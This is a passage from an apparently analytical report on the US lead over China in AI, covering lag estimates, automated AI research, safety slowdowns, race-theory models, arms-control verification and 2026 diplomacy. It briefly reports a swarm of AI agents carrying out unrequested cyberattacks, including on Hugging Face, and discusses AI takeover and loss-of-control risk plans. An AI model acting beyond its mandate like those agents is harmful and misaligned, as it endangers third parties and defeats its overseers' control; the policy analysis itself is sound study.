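| Never | In 6 months | In 30 months | 24 months |

In the middle case, the lag is still six months, but the gap in scores has grown from 12 points to 48. This case is the easiest to misread, because a newspaper could report that China was no further behind than before even though the American models had become far better than China's.

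The first case doesn't necessarily change the odds. If everything happens four times as fast, L and s both shrink to a quarter, and Φ(−L ÷ s) stays the same. But some delays, such as a lawsuit or a ban on a new data centre, wouldn't shrink, so they would be more likely to erase the shorter lead. Suppose the lead is 6 months, s is 10 months, and an independent source of delay has a standard deviation of 3 months. China's odds are then 28%. They rise to 35% after a fourfold speed-up that leaves this delay unchanged.

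### Why the gap might widen

Better models can do more of the work of building the next ones. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng argued in a December 2026 commentary, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, that this could turn a lead in capability into a lead in research speed. If American companies also managed to block distillation, the leader would gain more from its own models while its rivals gained less from them. Qi added that there isn't yet enough evidence to show that such a gap has formed.

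Compute could widen the gap further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute).

Finding better algorithms three times as fast with the same compute therefore takes nine times as much labour. Because each improvement is also harder to find than the last, Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about ten to double the company's overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

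In the same model, automating research could hurt China. If China has as much research labour as the United States but a seventh of the compute, it makes discoveries 38% as fast as the United States (√(1/7)). Once AI does the research, the amount of research labour also depends on chips, so China has a seventh of both and makes discoveries only a seventh as fast. Its large supply of AI graduates would no longer help make up for its shortage of chips.

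### Why it might close

Research may get harder faster than AI can speed it up. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), progress keeps accelerating with a fixed amount of research labour only if a 1% improvement in algorithms increases the discovery of further improvements by more than 1% (an elasticity above 1). Doubling the quality of algorithms raises their growth rate by 41% if the elasticity is 1.5, but cuts it by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5. In that second case, the leader would slow down first, while China was still finding the easier improvements.

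In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings make early automation of AI research much more likely, but runaway progress afterwards only moderately more likely. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims that compute would hold research back. Davidson warns that a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so developers can't discover them until they have more chips.

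Some of the gains would spread through published methods and research staff who change jobs, as earlier gains did, and theft could spread them faster. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. Stealing an automated researcher could help China reach AGI first, but stealing a finished AGI would only shorten the American lead.

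### Evidence from Chinese developers

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a Chinese company. The available evidence is mostly statements of intent, and none of it shows how much faster Chinese models are improving. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, said in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). A group of 35 Chinese researchers has also mapped five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

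If China was seven months behind Anthropic in October 2025, and Anthropic then improved 1.9 times as fast as before while Chinese developers kept to their old pace, China would have been more than nine months behind a year later. Estimates from late 2026 put the lag at about three months on a broad index and six to seven months in cybersecurity. Chinese developers have therefore probably sped up too, whether through their own automation, better methods or copying. This comparison is rough because METR's figure includes Anthropic's unreleased models and the measured lags don't.

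### Why unreleased models matter

Public lags compare release dates, but a country reaches AGI when a developer builds it. The two are related by

true lag = public lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay,

where each delay is the time between building a model and releasing it. Suppose the public lag is six months. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese ones for one month, the true lag is nine months. If those delays are the other way round, it is three.

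Some American models are ahead of what the public can use. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an internal model in OpenAI's loss data that performs better than GPT-6.2. At Anthropic, including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

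Outsiders can also learn about a change months late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

There is much less public information about unreleased Chinese models. On present evidence, public lags are more likely to understate the American lead than overstate it, but a Chinese company that kept a breakthrough secret would look weaker than it was. Secrecy therefore raises s as well as changing L. Companies also have a reason to keep their results secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

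### Published models of fast and slow progress

No published model seems to give each country's odds of reaching AGI first under fast and slow progress. The scenario *AI 2027* imagines a leading company, OpenBrain, racing against China, with other companies three to nine months behind. That range is an assumption of the story.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* compares three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. It predicts who would be involved in each, though not by how many months they would lead:

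| What AI improves | Countries likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | United States and allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | United States, its allies, China, the Gulf states and others | Lowest |

Software can improve fastest because developers can use the chips they already have. Forethought notes that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead gives a 3.2-fold advantage in effective compute; if progress were four times faster, it would give a hundredfold advantage. But new models take about three months to train, which limits how quickly a leader can use its discoveries.

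Building chip factories and power stations takes longer than improving software and depends more on industry, where China is strong. Forethought also describes a "bumpy" path, where software improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until better chips and more factories arrive. If AGI comes during the first burst, the United States would probably win. If it doesn't, China would have years to build chips and catch up.

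## Does a wide or a narrow US lead make a safety slowdown easier?

A wide lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down alone, because American developers could spend months on safety and still reach AGI first. A narrow lead may give both countries more reason to slow down together, but there is little evidence that it does. The current lead would allow only a short slowdown, and competition between American companies could prevent even that.

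A safety slowdown is a deliberate delay in building or deploying stronger AI, to allow time to make it safer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

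A year or two is much longer than the American lead, which is three to eight months by most recent measurements. Amodei also said the United States could slow down only to the extent that China wouldn't catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). He therefore needs a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both.

### The case for a wide lead

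A developer that is far ahead can stop, fix a problem and start again without losing first place. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much time they leave for safety work:

| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | 1–3 years | A lead that the US government secures |
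| C | 2–9 months | The leading company's own lead |
| D | Little or none | A small team inside a company does what it can |

Greenblatt put the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where safety has the least support. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much he thinks time matters.

The United States currently has a large enough lead for Plan C. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough for Plan B. Anthropic also expects that in a close race, companies would test models less before release and governments would be more reluctant to regulate. It thinks safety talks with China will go best if the United States is far ahead. The company would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its forecast of what controls can achieve needs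 independent support.

Even a two-year lead would fall well short of Plan A, which relies on cooperation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any likely American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would use the lead only if talks failed, with American developers going as slowly as they could without losing to China.

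In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the length of the US lead in months matters less than it seems. He estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China, somewhat more than the seven times implied by Epoch AI's figures. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, the American company could give up a four-month lead and rebuild it in about four and a half months.

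The past few years give some reason to doubt this. American companies have long had more compute, yet their lead has not kept growing, probably because Chinese developers copy many of their advances. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. He also warns that theft could suddenly erase a lead and suggests using part of a slowdown to improve security at American laboratories.

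### How long a pause would a lead pay for?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials believe their lead is about six months, with a standard deviation of four months. If the possible leads follow a bell curve, the chance that a pause of P months uses up the whole lead is

Φ((P − 6) ÷ 4).

After a four-month pause, the probability that China is ahead is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. There is already a 7% chance that China is secretly ahead, so the pause adds 24 percentage points. If the expected US lead is 12 months, a four-month pause has only about a 2% chance of losing it.

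A longer lead therefore allows a disproportionately longer pause. If officials will accept a 10% chance of falling behind, they can pause for less than a month with an expected lead of six months, but for almost seven months with an expected lead of 12. By the earlier estimates, chip controls add three to five months to the lead. Adding three months to the six-month lead in this example would cut the 31% chance of falling behind to 11%.

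These figures hold China's speed fixed, so that it makes four months of progress during a four-month pause. It could make less if its developers depend on copying American models, or more if the pause encouraged it to race:

| China's progress during a four-month pause | Expected lead of 6 months | Expected lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| 4 months | 31% | 2% |
| 6 months | 50% | 7% |

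Some slowdowns shorten the lead by much less time than they last. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

A waiting period before developers can use a new model to improve later ones would have a larger effect. Lifland's median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If only American companies had to wait, this delay would use up most of a six-month lead. In the example above, the chance of forfeiting the lead would be 27–40%.

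Developers also have to decide when to use their lead to pause. A pause is more productive if AI is already good enough to do much of the safety research, but waiting for that point means building more dangerous systems first. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* concludes that a company relying on its own lead should probably accept some risk early and save time to make sure it can safely hand the work over to AI. A short lead makes this choice harder because the company doesn't have time to pause at both stages.

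### The case for a narrow lead

Some people argue that a wide US lead would make China less willing to cooperate or the United States less willing to slow down, but few say outright that the United States should want a narrow lead.

Countries that are nearly equal have more to gain from a bargain. In an invented example, each country values winning at 1, losing at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. A race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and a joint slowdown has a 10% chance. The table gives each country's expected payoff:

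| Country | Race | Slow down, with equal chances of winning | Slow down, with present odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either country in an even race | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| United States, with a 90% chance of winning | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| China, with a 10% chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

In an even race, both countries prefer an equal deal to racing. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, it would rather race than accept an equal deal. Both countries would still rather slow down than race if the slowdown kept the US advantage, though China would gain little.

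China might reject such a deal anyway if it expected to become stronger later or refused to accept a lower status. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to push China towards a mutual deal, and don't conclude that it should give up its advantages.

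Beijing's response to Amodei suggests that China would see an attempt to preserve the US lead as hostile. His essay proposed a slowdown, but also called for an end to chip sales to China and a crackdown on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. But these were reactions to the proposed chip restrictions as well as to the lead, and Chinese state media might have criticised the plan however large the lead was.

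The writer Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A frightened China could pool its chips or steal more American technology. Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead would be worse, because the Communist Party could use advanced AI for repression and military power. That is a reason to avoid losing, but it doesn't show how large a lead is safe.

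A leader may also use its extra time to build stronger AI instead of safer AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) similarly accuses the American AI companies that called for a slowdown of still speeding up work on computing power and new models.

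In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that leading the industry makes it easier to spread good safety practices but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known mathematical model of this problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports the case for a wide lead, at least when the competitors can't make a deal. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

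The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of the lead matters most when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to cut corners as long as

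s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (e) is 0.8, a gap (Δ) of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.8 allows complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases: one where each team knows only its own capability, and one where no team knows even that. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. These are the average risks of disaster that their formulas give for some invented inputs:

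| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but may not when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and if skill matters a lot, a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

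The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. But a government can't forget what it knows about its own laboratories, so the practical question is whether the two countries should know more about each other.

The model leaves out much of what a slowdown would involve. Each team makes a single decision, so it can't pause, watch its rival and then restart. The teams also can't sign an agreement, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust or merging projects could help them escape the race. Teams that are nearly level are in the most danger without an agreement, so they may also have the most to gain from one.

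### Later models of technology races

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two countries:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)).

Here m is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably the country with the higher score wins. A country with a lead of 0.2 has a 60% chance of winning if m is 2 and an 88% chance if m is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result.

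The two models differ on when it is dangerous for countries to reveal their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that revealing them is generally more dangerous than keeping them private when enmity is at its highest. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this is true only if the race is also highly decisive. In their simulation with enmity of 0.9, openness was safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At low decisiveness, openness helps because countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

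Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States and Britain were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and had increased secrecy and spending. If AI follows the same pattern, reliable public measurements of the American lead could make the race safer now but more dangerous in the last months before AGI.

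False beliefs about a lead can be dangerous too. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. A narrow gap didn't encourage restraint in the space race either. The United States hurried to launch a satellite within four months of the Soviet Union's Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

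A wider lead isn't always safer in later models. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and others, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when a trailing country will deploy a risky technology. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. China is very capable, so a wide American lead is reassuring only if the two countries don't become bitter enemies.

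The country that finishes second can also cause harm. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which an accident by either side can hurt both. In those races, each country invests less in safety because its own precautions protect it less. Their assumption fits AGI better, since China could still deploy an unsafe system six months after the United States had built a safe one.

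### Rivalry among American companies

The United States can use its lead over China to slow down for safety only if its leading companies slow down together. Suppose the top American company is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company. If it pauses alone for four months, its domestic rival passes it after one month. The pause then delays frontier AI by one month instead of four, and the company that cared most about safety is no longer in the lead.

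Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how a domestic rival can matter more than a foreign one. Their model assumes the same enmity between all teams, but the formula also works for each rival separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is 0.5 behind the leading American company with enmity of 1, while a second American company is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.4. China's position would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5, but the American rival's would allow only 0.25, so a wider lead over China would not make the leader more careful.

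Companies may find it hard to slow down together even if they all want to. Amodei's plan calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, but he notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Anthropic has taken an easier step on its own by giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises, but they can't require its rivals to make any.

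Slowing down may set a company back less than it fears if rushing leads to mistakes that cause delays of their own. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company has good reason to avoid such setbacks even if its competitors keep going. But that argument only justifies a slowdown that saves at least as much time as it takes, and such a slowdown may be far shorter than a year or two.

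### What a slowdown would require

Both approaches need information, government support and some restraint by China, but in different forms:

| Requirement | Slowing down alone with a wide lead | Slowing down together with a narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the lead | The United States must know that its lead is longer than the delay | Each country must believe that it could lose |
| Government action | Washington must slow all the leading American companies | Both governments must slow their companies |
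| The rival's behaviour | China must not speed up enough to overtake | China must slow down too |

Better intelligence about Chinese models could add almost as much time for a pause as a longer lead would. In the example with an expected lead of six months, officials who accept a 10% risk of falling behind could pause for less than one month if the standard deviation is four months, but for about three and a half months if it is two. Public tests alone can't provide that certainty because they miss unreleased models.

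The US government currently shows little interest in imposing a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected the idea and that Congress was divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. A wider lead would weaken that objection but might not change the policy, because Trump also favours minimal regulation as a way to keep the United States dominant.

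A joint slowdown would need even more political support, since both governments would have to accept limits and check that the other was keeping to them. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still thinks it is worth seeking because he considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues. He wants a verified deal that would delay superintelligence until around 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, so their support for a deal shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

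China could do little to speed up during an American pause because it is short of chips. Its best option would be to pool the chips it has, which would probably take a year or two. A pause of a few months could end before China had finished, but a slowdown of two years would give it time to finish.

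## Do the forecasts favour racing or cooperation?

Whether the United States should race China or cooperate with it depends only partly on who is likely to reach AGI first. If the United States already has about an 80% chance of being first, racing can add at most 20 percentage points. Whether that gain is worth the danger depends on how bad a Chinese win would be and how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, and people disagree widely about both.

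### How the lead entered American policy

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that predicted AGI as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China wasn't "at all out of the game yet". His case for urgency required only a real chance that China could win, not a forecast that it would. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

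That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's report as calling the two countries "neck and neck", but the phrase referred to emerging technologies in general. That month, Manifold's traders gave an American company an 89% chance of building the first publicly available AGI.

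Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained the proposal in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI, so the United States had to be the first mover, probably through government contracts with AI companies. His argument applies whether the American lead is two months or two years.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan aimed for global dominance in AI through lighter regulation, faster data centre construction and exports of American technology to allies, but didn't propose a government project to build AGI.

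Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. China also published its own plan for global AI governance, with shared safety standards and more help for developing countries. These proposals suit a country that is behind, since common rules could restrain the leader and sharing would spread the leader's technology. The proposals may still be sincere, but China's support for cooperation might weaken if it took the lead.

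### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. A few days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leaders agreed to the alert channel and to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's State Council kept writing "AI".

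Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump said that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for human control of AI with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

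The clearest result was on weapons, where Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit.

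None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they barely affect who reaches AGI first. They could still prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Amodei has asked Congress to go further. His November essay set out five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Three cover risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. The other two would slow development, one through a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement and the other through broader pacing of frontier AI. The usual objection is that China wouldn't slow down too. Leavy (2026) raised it against Amodei's earlier essay in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and sided with Trump.

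### Why the same lead supports opposite policies

People can use a lead of any size to argue for either policy:

| US lead | Reason to race | Reason to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Large | The United States should protect it | The United States has time to negotiate |
| Small | The United States must speed up or lose | Neither country can be careful and still win |

Bessent's argument is in the top left of this table and the commission's is in the bottom left. Both favour racing, though one starts from an American advantage and the other from near equality.

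Amodei's change of position shows how little the lead may matter. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September he wanted to slow down. Most estimates of the American lead were around six to eight months both times, but his view of the danger had changed.

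If someone cites the lead, we can therefore check whether their argument depends on it by asking what size of lead would change their mind.

### When does racing pay?

Racing is worthwhile if

increase in the chance of US-first × extra value of US-first > increase in catastrophe risk × cost of catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented values, that racing raises the United States' chance of reaching AGI first from 80% to 88%, that an American AGI is worth 30 units more than a Chinese one, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units. The expected benefit of racing is then 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 units. Each percentage point of added catastrophe risk is an expected loss of 1 unit, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.4 percentage points of risk.

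Even a race that guaranteed an American win would be worth only 0.20 × 30 = 6 units. This table gives the most extra risk, in percentage points, that would be worth accepting under other assumptions:

| Chance of US-first without and with racing | US-first worth 10 units more | 30 units more | 90 units more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 98% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 80% and 88% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 80% and 100% | 2 | 6 | 18 |
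| 50% and 75% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

How people value the outcomes matters at least as much as the forecast. People who think a Chinese AGI would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe (the right-hand column) can justify a lot of risk, while those who see little difference between the two countries' AGIs can justify almost none.

Estimates of the risk vary even more. A senior Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At 10%, racing stops being worthwhile in the main example once it increases the risk by about a quarter. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could support racing unless it made a catastrophe nearly six times as likely.

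The example leaves out the possibilities that China responds to an American race by speeding up and that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. If China speeds up and the American chance rises only to 82%, the acceptable extra risk falls from 2.4 points to 0.6. If a catastrophe is 10 points more likely when China is first, then making a Chinese win 8 points less likely reduces the risk by 0.8 points. The United States could then accept 3.2 points of extra risk from its own haste.

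### Arguments for racing

The best argument for racing is that China wouldn't slow down just because the United States did. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, the country that comes second may never recover. A one-party state with such an advantage could monitor its own citizens almost completely and dictate terms to other countries. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would create "significant national security risk", ABC News reported.

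An agreement could also constrain the United States more than China, because American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose a company that broke the rules, while China could more easily hide a violation. Supporters of racing can share all their opponents' fears about AI and still conclude that the more careful country should reach AGI first.

Bauschard replies that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

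His first question can be partly answered, since a lead of a few months would matter little at today's pace of progress but could amount to years of progress at that pace if AI were doing most of the research. His second point is harder to answer, because the more powerful someone expects AGI to be, the less they can assume that it will be controllable.

### Arguments for cooperation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions that could motivate a race are also reasons to avoid one. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that countries act rationally to survive. If both are true, a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leading country before it wins. The paper also argues that haste would make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a government with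 so much power might undermine the liberal democracy it was racing to protect.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a conflict to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any country trying to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. They hoped this threat would deter a race, though critics have questioned whether it would be credible enough.

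Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. These invented payoffs for the United States describe a trust dilemma:

| | China cooperates | China races |
|---|---|---|
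| United States cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 8 | 4 |

If the chance that China cooperates is p, cooperating is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above two-thirds. If racing against a cooperative China were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better for the United States at any value of p, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

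Which dilemma applies can depend on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12 if the country keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control. Racing alone is worth less than the 10 from mutual cooperation once the chance of losing control is above about 17%. A president who thinks the chance is 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one who thinks it is 30% sees a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

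Cooperation can still fail in a trust dilemma. American officials who accuse China of smuggling chips and copying models would find it hard to believe that there is a two-thirds chance it will comply. Leaders may also care more about prestige or the economy than Katzke and Futerman assume. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

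### Could each country check on the other?

An agreement to slow down would be much easier to trust if each country could check the other's compliance. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could count the chips inside and look for signs of large training runs.

Smaller projects would be harder to detect, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous. If algorithms kept improving about 3.6-fold a year, the rate assumed in the earlier lag formula, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 28,000 in a year and 8,000 in two. The agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its limit on training or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than chips. Inspectors in China would also start without a reliable count, since nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

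Imperfect inspections could still be useful. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, the project would have a 28% chance of staying hidden for one year and an 8% chance for two (0.9¹² and 0.9²⁴). Those odds might deter a government that expected its project to take two years.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. Using such evaluators between rival countries would create a new problem, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a laboratory is complying may also learn how its models work. American and Chinese companies would both worry about theft.

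Past arms agreements suggest that inspections matter. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed on-site inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, but by then it had lasted for decades. An AI agreement would probably work less well, because algorithms are harder to count than missiles.

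China also has reasons to doubt that the United States would comply with a deal. Trump has said he won't allow strong regulation of AI, and a later president or Congress could abandon any deal he made.

### Do race forecasts make themselves true?

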